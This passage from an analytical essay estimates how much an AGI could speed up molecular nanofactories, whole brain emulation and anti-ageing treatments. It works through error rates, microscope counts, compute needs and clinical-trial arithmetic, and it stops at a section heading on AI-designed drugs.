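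Nobody has yet reported placing a carbon pair on a diamond surface, and the imaging problems that stopped Moriarty remain. Working on an easier material, CBN has reached the first step of the Nanofactory Collaboration's plan and the start of the second, several years after the plan called for the first three to be finished. It hasn't demonstrated a reloadable tool, many tools working at once, or a product that does useful work.

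### From four atoms to a milligram

Multiplying the four yields in the table gives about a 70% chance of completing the pair of four-carbon chains. But a 50-step sequence in which each step works 93% of the time would succeed less than 3% of the time. For a million-step sequence to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, each step's failure rate could be no higher than about seven in ten million.

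No plausible improvement to a single tool will soon make errors that rare, so a practical system has to find and correct them. A second attempt would raise a 93% yield to 99.5% if failed attempts left the site unchanged, but some damage it. In 9 of the 351 attempts in the table, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the neighbouring silicon, which left an extra reactive spot. Repairing that takes a different tool that can put hydrogen back.

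The builder could also make small blocks, throw away the faulty ones and join the rest. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, all ten steps in a block succeed about 48% of the time, so making five good ten-step blocks takes about 100 steps on average. Making the same 50-step product as a single piece and inspecting it only at the end takes nearly 1,900. Drexler's designs rely on joining small components into larger ones. CBN has not yet lifted a finished block off the silicon and attached it to another.

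Even proving that a tool is reliable takes many trials. If a tool works in all of 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million trials, an experimenter needs about three million trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, which is probably much faster than CBN can work now, this would take nearly six years on one microscope.

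Scale is a bigger problem. A milligram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^19 atoms, or 2.5 × 10^19 pairs. A million tools, each placing one pair every second without a mistake, would need about 800,000 years. If each tool worked a million times faster, which might be possible by Drexler's argument about small machines, the job would take about 290 days.

Another way is to use more tools. Making the milligram in a day at one pair per second per tool takes about 3 × 10^14 tools. A conventional factory making a million tools per second would need nine years to produce that many, so the tools have to help build more tools, and the doubling formula applies. One machine with one tool would reach that number after about 48 doublings.

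The doubling time depends on the size of the machine and the speed of its tool. Suppose a self-copying machine contains 100 million atoms, about a thousandth as many as a bacterium. If it places one pair of atoms per second, a copy takes 19 months and 48 doublings take 76 years. At a thousand pairs per second, a copy takes 14 hours. Fewer machines are then needed to make the milligram in a day, so 38 doublings are enough, which take about three weeks. These figures leave out the supply of raw materials, energy and fresh tool molecules, any of which could be the slowest part.

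CBN's present method is poorly suited to this kind of growth. Each placement uses up a tool molecule that chemists made in a flask, and each microscope works on one site at a time. A machine that copies itself would have to reload its tools and make its own arms, supports and controls. Nobody has published a design complete enough for others to count the different reactions this would take and test each one.

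### The route through proteins

Drexler's original path avoids the problem of making the first machines in large numbers. Bacteria in a flask can copy a gene overnight and produce a milligram of the protein it encodes, which is about 10^16 molecules for a medium-sized protein. They build each molecule by joining amino acids in the right order, at room temperature and without a microscope.

For about 40 years the obstacle was design, because nobody could reliably choose a chain of amino acids that would fold into a new and useful shape. Drexler argues that AI has now "unblocked" this path, thanks to AlphaFold and newer models that generate proteins nobody has seen in nature. He has a good case that the design bottleneck is now much smaller, but his essay gives no example of a designed protein machine that positions reactive molecules and builds something with them.

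He also concedes that a long series of developments is still to come, from systems of several proteins working together through several further generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again, with AI determining how fast the work proceeds. This may be true of the early generations, because a laboratory can order the gene for a new protein and test the result within weeks. It is less convincing for the later ones, where engineers would have to measure how new materials behave before they could design with them.

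Moving from soft machines to stiff ones looks particularly difficult. Proteins are flexible, and the formula for thermal motion shows how quickly positional error grows as the support gets softer. titotal asks why a flexible biological machine should hold a reactive tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. Protein machines also normally work in water, where the bare carbon pair on CBN's tool would react almost at once with whatever was nearby. Protein machines would need gentler reactions, so the protein route can't simply adopt CBN's chemistry and run it in parallel.

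Work on soft machines has produced encouraging results, though. Chemists in Britain have built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule, carries it to another position and releases it as the acidity of the liquid changes. Other groups have folded strands of DNA into cubes, spheres and flasks. Richard Jones, who doubts that diamond machines will work, thinks that reusing the components of living cells is the quickest route to advanced nanotechnology. He and Drexler roughly agree on where to begin, but disagree about whether engineers should later move on to rigid materials.

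A goal much more modest than a diamond nanofactory can still be valuable. Protein machines that make one useful material would count as atomically precise manufacturing in a limited sense, and they wouldn't depend on solving friction between diamond gears. Anyone proposing this easier goal shouldn't also claim the strength or speed that Drexler calculated for diamond.

### What an AGI could shorten

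Most of the remaining steps mix design with something else:

| Missing step | What an AGI could do by thinking | What would still take experiments or equipment |
|---|---|---|
| A larger set of tools and reactions | Propose molecules and predict which reactions are promising | Make each tool and measure how often it works |
| Automatic inspection and repair | Write the control software and plan the repairs | Show that errors are visible and repairable |
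| Tools that can be reloaded | Design the reloading cycle | Test whether a tool survives thousands of cycles |
| Stiff moving parts | Design gears, bearings and arms | Measure friction, wear and heating |
| A machine that copies itself | Design the whole system and simulate parts of it | Build the first one and find out why it fails |
| A milligram or more of product | Plan how the machines multiply | Supply power, materials and enough machines |

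An AGI would probably help most with the first three. CBN's redesigned tool shows that a small change to a molecule can have a large effect, and an AGI could examine millions of such changes before choosing which ones to make. Reversing the microscope was also a design idea, one that someone could have had years earlier, although testing it took custom probes and a good deal of laboratory work.

AI is also starting to operate the instruments. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed a system that manipulates individual molecules. Software that prepares the microscope and repeats an operation day and night could collect statistics much faster than a person. Samples would still have to be prepared, the equipment cooled, and each extra microscope built in a workshop.

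The formula for research time gives a rough idea of how much time AGI could save. In 2023, titotal guessed that the technology would take at least 60 years at the current rate, if it was possible at all. Suppose it would take exactly 60 years, half of them spent thinking. Making the thinking 100 times faster reduces the total to about 30 years. If better choices also cut the experimental time to a quarter, the total falls to about eight. These inputs are all guesses or assumptions, and the 60-year figure was for a tiny field with little money, so a large human effort might also go faster. But the example shows that finishing in one or two years requires either a much larger cut in experimental time or a far shorter path than titotal expected.

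Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued with titotal about this in the comments on the 2023 post. He thinks a million superintelligences, with people willing to carry out their instructions, could do far more of the necessary research in a few years than humanity has so far. He put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, but the chance that it would be made of diamond-like material at only about 5%. titotal replied that experiments would slow the AIs down, because people would run them at human speed and a specialised robotic laboratory would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought building one might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most. Both admitted their numbers were guesses.

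CBN's results partly support each of them. They show that a well-chosen tool and material can overcome an obstacle that had seemed nearly insurmountable, which is the kind of progress Kokotajlo expects from greater intelligence. But the best available calculations couldn't predict which of two bonds would break, so a faster thinker using the same methods would still have had to run the experiment. More accurate simulation would help with a question that small, but much less with wear in a machine of 100 million atoms.

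An AGI might therefore produce detailed designs for tools, repair procedures and even a complete nanofactory within a year or two. A working nanofactory on the same schedule is much less certain, because it requires a long series of new reactions to work and a first machine that can copy itself. Once that machine existed, going from one machine to an output of a milligram a day might take only weeks, so most of the uncertainty about the date comes from the earlier experiments. Signs of progress would include other labs replicating the carbon results, a tool that can place a fragment and reload thousands of times, and a block built in one place and attached in another.

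## Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation mostly requires measuring and copying something that already exists, whereas a nanofactory requires a long series of inventions. Emulation is therefore a good test of what an AGI could do when the main shortage is data.

A strict goal would be a computer model of one person's brain that runs at normal speed for a month, learns new things in that time and remembers what the person knew. An easier goal is a generic human brain model, built from measurements of many people and without any individual's memories. Forecasts usually refer to the easier goal, and often to running the model for only a few seconds, but people who hope to survive death by "uploading" need the harder one.

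Known physics probably allows both, since neurons obey the same chemistry as other cells. But simulating every atom in a brain is infeasible, so the goal depends on whether a much coarser description is good enough, and nobody yet knows how coarse it can be.

### Simulation and emulation

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap to whole brain emulation in 2008, when the subject was still largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews developments since then. Like the roadmap, it distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes and effects, at a chosen level of detail.

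Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if someone asks it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up an answer, because a diary holds far too little information to reconstruct the brain that wrote it. An emulation would either contain the memory or lack it for the same reason the person did. An AGI could probably write convincing imitations of people long before anyone could emulate a brain, so researchers proposing a project should state which of the two they intend to produce.

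Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven features:

- how accurate the wiring is
- what share of the neurons the model includes (at least 90% for a "whole" brain)
- how many types of cell it distinguishes
- whether connections change with experience
- how much detail it gives inside each neuron
- whether it includes neuromodulation, the chemical signals that adjust many neurons at once
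- how finely it divides time

They set a minimum level for a model to count as an emulation and treat its accuracy as a separate question. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by the project's leader, Schons, gives a shorter list of requirements: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model has all of these, even for a worm.

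### Progress since 2008

A connectome is a map of neurons and the synapses, or junctions, through which they signal to one another. The table shows how far researchers have got with five animals, according to Schons and to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recordings of single neurons | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten, the first from 1986 | About half the neurons, for minutes | Crawling towards a chemical, with 136 neurons |
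| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80%, roughly once a second | Eye control; holding position in a current |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Large regions, but not every neuron separately | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million | Pieces of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Tiny samples from patients | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

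The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on small animals. Recording of neural activity has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, counting both the number of neurons and how often each is measured. But nobody has recorded every signal from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal.

The worm C. elegans is the hardest case for optimists to explain. Researchers have had its wiring map for four decades, and any home computer can run a model of 300 neurons, yet nobody has emulated the worm. This is partly because wiring alone does not determine what the neurons do. One team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

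There are also too few recordings. A machine-learning model trained on 284 worms could predict their neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Schons replies to critics that the worm is unusually hard to record because it twists and swings its head as it crawls. This is a fair point, and the field is also small, with fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on brain emulation. A well-funded effort therefore might not need another forty years to emulate the worm, but forty years without an emulation do show that a wiring map and a fast enough computer are not sufficient.

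### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

The best evidence of how well a brain's wiring can predict its activity comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the fly's connectome in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. They tuned only one number, the strength of a synapse, and used the same value everywhere. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% matched experiments.

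In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (March 2026), Andregg announced that his company, Eon Systems, had connected this type of model to a simulated body. He claimed "91% behavior accuracy". The figure matches Shiu's earlier result, which came from a brain model without a body. If the figure comes from that result, it does not measure how well the simulated fly behaves.

The company's video attracted millions of views. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes it as showing a virtual fly that wanders around a sandpit looking for banana and stops to groom itself, beside a display of the fly's brain activity. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed measures of success.

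The fly is not yet an emulation by the standards of the 2025 report. Andregg lists four ingredients: the connections, the number of synapses in each, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the simple threshold model. Learning and neuromodulation are missing. The walking is also weak evidence about the brain model, because other researchers have made simulated flies walk and fly using controllers trained without a connectome. To judge the result, an outsider would need to know which movements the brain model controlled and how the fly behaved when someone scrambled its wiring. Joining a whole-brain model to a body is still useful because it lets researchers test the model on behaviour.

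### Scanning a brain

A memo posted on LessWrong in 2026, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, divides the remaining work into scanning, which records the state of one particular brain, and modelling, which supplies the rules by which any brain runs. A scan takes several steps:

1. Technicians preserve the dead brain with chemicals and cut it up. For electron microscopy, the slices have to be about 30 nanometres thick.
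2. For expansion microscopy, they instead soak small blocks in a gel that swells and stretches the tissue to about 20 times its original width. Ordinary light microscopes can then make out synapses.
3. They stain the tissue. In expansion microscopy, the stains can include antibodies that stick to chosen proteins and glow.
4. Microscopes image all of it.
5. Software traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes.

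Electron microscopes show shapes clearly but can't distinguish most of the proteins that make one synapse behave differently from another. Expansion microscopy can show four to six proteins at a time, and up to about 20 if technicians stain and image the tissue repeatedly.

All these methods destroy the brain. Scanning a living one would need a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres, while magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reaches about 100,000 nanometres. Light can resolve much smaller details than MRI, but only in the outermost millimetre or so of the brain. The memo's author doubts that a superintelligence would find a harmless alternative, because it would have to get petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) out of living tissue. He admits he hasn't tried very hard to think of one.

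In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of a mouse connectome. Schons reports the figures as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading, so correcting the software's mistakes would take more than 95% of the money. The Trust was already assuming some progress, since its estimate comes to $100–300 per neuron and Schons puts the present cost for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron.

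AI can remove the proofreading cost much more easily than the imaging cost. A proofreader looks at existing images and decides whether two fragments belong to the same neuron. Software can learn this from neurons that people have traced, and its owners can run as many copies as they can afford. In 2025 Google released a tool that, according to Schons, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That would cut Wellcome's estimate for proofreading to roughly $90–260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. An AGI that traced neurons as well as an expert could eliminate the remaining human proofreading.

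Imaging has no such shortcut, because light or electrons have to reach every part of the tissue. An AGI could design a faster microscope or work out which regions need less detail, but someone would still have to build and run the machines.

People disagree about how long it will take to map a mouse connectome. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, says researchers expect it to take another 10 to 15 years. Schons sees a path to one in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one at "the low hundreds of millions".

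Automatic tracing is essential for mapping a human brain. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex imaged so far, experts needed over 3.5 hours to correct the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. Even if correction were 80 times faster, it would take nearly two million person-years.

### How many microscopes a human brain needs

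The memo's calculation for electron microscopy starts with 20 machines scanning a mouse brain for four years, which is 80 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume:

80 × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

Nobody appears to have scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution, although the memo describes the scan as if it had already happened. The figure of 80 microscope-years is therefore an estimate, and it is on the low side. The memo gives a speed of 100–200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second for the best machines. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 voxels ten nanometres wide, so scanning it would take 80 to 160 microscope-years. Wellcome's plan, as Schons reports it, was to use 20 machines for about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain might therefore need 190,000 to 380,000 microscope-years.

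Expansion microscopy is slower today but has more room to improve. The best published method took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Other light microscopes are 56 times faster but can't yet resolve enough detail. A microscope with their speed and the slower method's detail would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in one year would then take about 16,000 microscopes, which would cost $3–4 billion at $175,000–250,000 each.

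The figure of 16,000 microscopes assumes a single round of staining. Showing 20 proteins takes about four rounds, which raises the total to around 64,000. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels, more than current staining methods can handle. The scale of the work therefore depends largely on which proteins matter, and until researchers know this, an estimate of the number of microscopes could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

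Keeping the images would let analysts go back for details they had missed. But the images would fill at least two zettabytes, about a million times the roughly two petabytes needed to describe the wiring. And if the technicians never stained for an important protein, later analysis could not recover it.

### Why learning is harder to model than signalling

When signals reach a neuron, its voltage changes within thousandths of a second. Physiologists have had good equations for this since the 1950s. They can put an electrode into a living cell, apply a current, record the response and repeat the test on the same cell many times.

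But the equations contain numbers that vary from cell to cell, and finding them is a bigger problem than the LessWrong memo suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers have measured them for only a small part of the worm's nervous system, and that nobody can yet reliably infer what a neuron does from its structure. Measuring them throughout a human brain is not currently possible. The best recordings follow a million cells at 20 readings per second. Recording every neuron at 200 readings per second would take 700 times as much data for a mouse and 860,000 times as much for a human, and the instruments would have to reach every part of a living brain.

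For a human, then, the numbers will have to come from dead tissue, so researchers first have to learn how structure relates to activity in animals where they can measure both. The most advanced such project has recorded the activity of over 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. It has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

As a brain learns, its synapses become stronger or weaker over minutes to hours, and its neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days to weeks. Most models leave these changes out. The memo compares them to an AI model with frozen weights, whose internal settings no longer change. According to the memo, such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a new memory. An emulation meant to last a month needs the rules by which synapses change, so those rules are the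 main scientific bottleneck for the strict deliverable.

The synaptic changes caused by learning are hard to find because researchers can't watch the same synapse change in enough detail. They have to kill the tissue to see a synapse's structure and proteins, so they can examine each synapse this way only once. Comparing animals killed before learning with others killed afterward is of limited help, because individuals also differ for other reasons. Up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same age and sex, and a change caused by learning could easily be missed among these differences.

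The changes also depend on long chains of chemical reactions inside the cell, including those that switch on genes and make proteins. Sleep, hormones and stress affect them too. Existing formulas fit the changes that occur when scientists stimulate neurons in a fixed pattern in the laboratory, but researchers don't know whether these formulas hold for the irregular activity of a living brain.

The memo argues that small errors in these rules would matter a great deal. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair memory formation. By contrast, patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which the memo presents as a sign that fast signalling is robust. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble a person on long-term medication, recognisable but with an altered personality.

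This evidence doesn't separate fast signalling from slow change as clearly as he suggests. Benzodiazepines work within minutes by strengthening fast inhibitory signals, so fast signalling is sensitive too. Losing one region of the brain is also very different from having a small error in every neuron. It is safer to conclude that errors in either fast signalling or slow change could alter the person.

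### Experiments that could supply the missing rules

The modeller needs many observations that each record how a neuron of a known type, in a known state, changed when it received certain inputs for a certain time. Scans that average over thousands of neurons probably can't provide them, because many different rules for single synapses would produce the same average.

One source of data is neurons grown in dishes. Robots would grow them from stem cells, stimulate them, preserve them at set times and measure their proteins. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own simple rule, but far more could be needed if the rule depends on what neighbouring cells are doing. The memo doesn't say which is more likely, so the cost of modelling is uncertain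 by a factor of at least 50.

Simulating the molecules inside a synapse would avoid much of the laboratory work. Each measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much by simulation as in the laboratory, but a simulation shows every step of a change instead of a single snapshot. An AGI could also invent faster simulation methods, whereas it can't make a cell grow much faster. Someone would still have to check the results against real neurons.

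Neither method shows whether an emulation of a whole animal would behave correctly. To test this, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend measuring wiring, proteins and neural activity in the same individual animals, using worms, fish and flies. Modellers could then remove one feature at a time, such as neuromodulation, and see whether the model still behaves like the animal. The results would also show which proteins to stain for in a human brain scan. The work is repetitive and suits robots, so an AGI with good laboratories could do much of it in parallel.

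### How many chips an emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data limits brain models more fundamentally than computing does. For example, a 2024 project at Fudan University in China had enough hardware, about 14,000 graphics processors, to run a model with all 86 billion human neurons, though at 1/120th of normal speed. But the researchers lacked the data to connect the neurons correctly, so they guessed most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head. They gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number according to Schons.

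The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 processors like the H100, with 20,000 as the central figure, and could run at up to about five times normal speed. The calculations relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude, which also mostly wrote the appendices that contain the details, so the numbers need checking.

Some of the memo's figures hold up well. The 2025 report gives 15–30 kilobytes of memory per neuron for a mouse. For 86 billion human neurons, this comes to 1.3–2.6 petabytes, close to the memo's starting figure of 2.7 petabytes. Schons also arrives at about 20,000 processors, but both estimates draw on the same project's data, so this isn't independent confirmation.

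The report gives a computing speed of about 0.1 petaflops for a mouse (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), while Schons gives 5–10. The difference seems to arise because the lower figure counts only neurons. In the memo, synapses account for 98% of the computation, so including them would multiply the report's figure by about 50, to roughly 5 petaflops, the low end of Schons's range.

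The memo's central estimate of 20,000 H100s is less secure. The memo says that an emulation able to learn has to keep 3–5 petabytes in memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so that would take about 37,500 to 62,500 processors, and only the top of the memo's range is that high. The appendix explains that the central estimate is lower because it assumes programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves, which nobody has tested. The memo also assumes about 2,000 synapses per neuron, whereas Schons's figure implies 3,000 to 6,000. If he is right, the memory needed could be up to three times larger.

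Newer chips would reduce the number needed. The report mentions a processor with 288 gigabytes of memory, and 10,000 to 17,000 of them would hold 3–5 petabytes. So "tens of thousands of H100s" is a reasonable estimate, but it could be several times too low.

The speed is unproven too. A simple program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although most neurons fire only a few times a second. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives should make the whole model run 10 to 50 times faster, but nobody has shown this on a network spread over tens of thousands of processors. Passing messages between chips takes up much of the time on such a network, and this slowed the Fudan model.

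None of this would stop a rich laboratory from running one emulation. By the memo's forecast, the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so even 60,000 would be 0.15% of them. Running many emulations as a workforce makes much less sense, because at $2 per processor-hour, the central estimate comes to $40,000 an hour for each emulation, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

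### How long it would take after AGI

Without AGI, Schons optimistically expects a first human emulation by the late 2040s, but says it could come 20 to 50 years later. He means a generic brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. The LessWrong memo argues that even if AGI arrived tomorrow, an emulation would still take about a year or more, because three slow steps have to follow one another:

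| Step | Estimated time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules of synaptic change | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Test the whole process on mice | 2–4 months | Each round of scanning, modelling and correction takes weeks or more |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation and the number of microscopes |

The steps take 7 to 20 months in total. The team has to scan mice before humans because a human scan is expensive and irreversible. If the team finds out afterwards that it needed data on another protein, it has lost the only copy of that brain. Mouse scans should be fairly cheap by then. With the faster kind of expansion microscopy, a mouse brain would take about seven microscope-years, so 80 microscopes could image one in about a month.

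Parts of this schedule could be shorter. The wait of one to three months applies to human neurons grown from stem cells. Mouse neurons form working synapses in a dish within a few weeks, and surgeons sometimes remove living human brain tissue that already contains mature synapses. An AGI could use mouse neurons and surgical tissue for many of the early experiments while the stem cells grew.

Other parts of the timeline look too short. The argument is introduced as being about AGI, but it relies on a superintelligence that has already removed every obstacle except the physical ones. It also assumes about $10 billion of equipment. The first AGI might have neither the ability nor the laboratories, and getting them would take additional time.

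Imaging a human brain in three months with one round of staining takes about 64,000 microscopes. According to one of the memo's appendices, the world makes a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The author expects factories to build the microscopes while the biologists work on the rules, which is possible because the instruments are fairly simple. But most new factories take one to two years to build, and the mouse tests might show that the microscopes need a different design. The team would have to either wait or order tens of thousands of microscopes before knowing exactly what they must detect.

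Testing learning also takes time. To show that an emulated mouse changes over a year as the real mouse would have, researchers have to observe real mice for a year. They can start before the emulation exists, but only if they already know which behaviour to record and have a way to compare it with that of an animal whose brain they later destroy. A shorter test would leave the later months unchecked.

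Emulation would take 40 months, or more than three years, if the rules take 12 months to find, the mice need three rounds of four months each, the long test takes a year and the human scan takes four months. Any delay for factories or for permission to scan a person would add to this. The memo's summary says emulation could come several years after AGI but probably not several months, which fits this total better than the memo's most optimistic case does.

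Schons's forecast of the late 2040s is about 22 years from 2026. An AGI could reduce that to one year only if no more than about 5% of the time is waiting that neither money nor better planning can shorten. That may be true of a field with so few people, where much of the delay comes from hiring, funding and proofreading. But Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent steps. If unavoidable waiting makes up 15% of the 22 years, the minimum is a little over three years.

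Building a fish or fly emulation that can learn would narrow this range more than further calculation would. Schons thinks a brain that small could be emulated accurately within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If the emulation worked with a handful of protein labels and a simple rule for synapses, the short schedule for humans would be much more believable. If it needed hundreds of labels, the human scan would first require staining methods that don't yet exist, and then many times more microscopes than the memo allows for.

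## Slowing ageing and extending life

Brain emulation waits mainly for measurements. Treatments for ageing wait mainly for time to pass, because it can take years to see whether one has worked. How many years depends on what the proposer is promising. People use "defeating ageing" to mean at least four things, from easiest to hardest:

- a drug for one disease of ageing, such as scarring of the lungs
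- a treatment that slows ageing as a whole, so that cancer, heart disease and dementia all arrive later
- reversal of damage that has already happened, such as lost vision
- an indefinite lifespan, in which the risk of death stops rising with age

### What would count as proof

To test a drug for one disease, doctors give it to some patients and a placebo (an inactive copy) to others, then compare how the disease develops. For many diseases, a year is long enough.

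A treatment that slows ageing takes much longer to test, even if it works well. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. Suppose a trial gives 70-year-olds a treatment that slows this rise by a fifth. They start out no healthier than the comparison group and the difference builds up slowly, so over six years they would have only about 5% fewer deaths. If untreated people start with a 2% yearly risk of dying, a six-year trial would need about 70,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting the effect. A 12-year trial would need fewer than 7,000. Even a treatment that stopped ageing completely would prevent only about a quarter of the deaths in the first six years.

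A trial that counts new illnesses as well as deaths needs fewer participants. The best-known such plan, TAME, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years to see whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays several diseases of ageing at once. Its organisers struggled for years to raise the money.

Reversing ageing is probably harder than slowing it but easier to demonstrate, because a person's sight or strength would improve within weeks or months. That improvement would show that one organ works better, but not that the person will live longer.

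No trial can prove an indefinite lifespan. The longest well-documented human life lasted 122 years, so a 75-year-old who received a perfect treatment tomorrow would not break the record for another 47 years. One testable goal would be for treated 80-year-olds to die, for ten years, at the same rate as today's 50-year-olds.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei predicts that powerful AI will bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He expects this progress to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years.

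He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are often new tools for measuring or altering living things. He thinks many more brilliant researchers could make them at least ten times as often, because most of the discoveries don't depend on one another. In his picture the AI runs the whole research process, including new experiments, so it would not be limited to analysing existing data. He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because slow experiments would still limit the pace.

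The claim about tools is fairly convincing. The argument that those tools will lead to treatments is weaker, because even the best tools have been slow to do so. Biologists showed in 2012 that they could use CRISPR to cut DNA at chosen places, but regulators didn't approve the first CRISPR treatment until late 2023.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit takes a huge study. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well and won approval in nine months, and he considers about a year per drug realistic. This is a good argument for many diseases, but the vaccine trials finished quickly because enough people in the placebo group caught the virus within months. Ageing is too slow for a trial to show results that quickly, however good the treatment.

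His case for a lifespan of 150 is weaker still. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so a second doubling would continue the trend. He accepts that the first doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, and that slowing ageing would take different methods. The second doubling would also be a much larger task. If the risk of death doubles every eight years, halving it at every age adds only about eight years of life. Adding 70 years that way would mean cutting the risk more than 400-fold, so curing diseases one by one is unlikely to be enough.

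At Davos in 2025, Dario Amodei stated the argument more conditionally. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* quotes him as saying that if doubling the lifespan would otherwise take 100 years, AI might do it in five to ten. Nobody knows whether it could be done in 100 years without AI. As evidence that doubling is possible, his essay mentions turtles that live 200 years and drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. Some careful tests have found smaller effects. When three American laboratories gave mice the drug rapamycin from the age of 20 months, it extended life by about 14% in females and 9% in males.

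### Where drug candidates fail

Critics from drug development reply that most candidates fail because researchers misjudged the biology. A drug can do what its designer intended and still not help if the protein it blocks wasn't causing the disease. Phase I trials mainly check safety in a small group, phase II trials look for a benefit in patients, and phase III trials try to confirm it in a larger group. According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods, about 7.9% of drugs that enter phase I win approval.

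*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) examined the record of companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind its percentages. In phase I, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded (about 87%), compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. In phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, which the study describes as about average for the industry.

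*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets this as a sign that AI is good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but doesn't yet show which targets matter. Even the phase I success may overstate AI's ability. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most of these programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

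The investment analysis firm PitchBook is more hopeful. It compares the 40% success rate in phase II with a current industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But the 40% comes from only ten trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, which is too wide a range to tell whether AI has helped. The study also counted old drugs that companies had used AI to match to new diseases, so not every "AI-discovered" drug is a molecule that AI designed.

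Industry success rates are typically about 52% in phase I, 29% in phase II, 58% in phase III and 91% at the final review, for an overall rate of about 7.9%. Raising the phase I rate to 87% would lift the overall rate to about 13%, while raising the phase II rate to 80% instead would lift it to about 22%. An AGI that understood disease well enough to choose the right targets would therefore help more than one that only designed safer molecules.

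It could also test many targets at once. If each of ten drugs has a 29% chance of succeeding in phase II, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. The 97% figure holds only if the drugs fail for different reasons. Ten drugs based on the same mistaken theory of a disease would probably all fail.

### The AI-designed drug that has gone furthest

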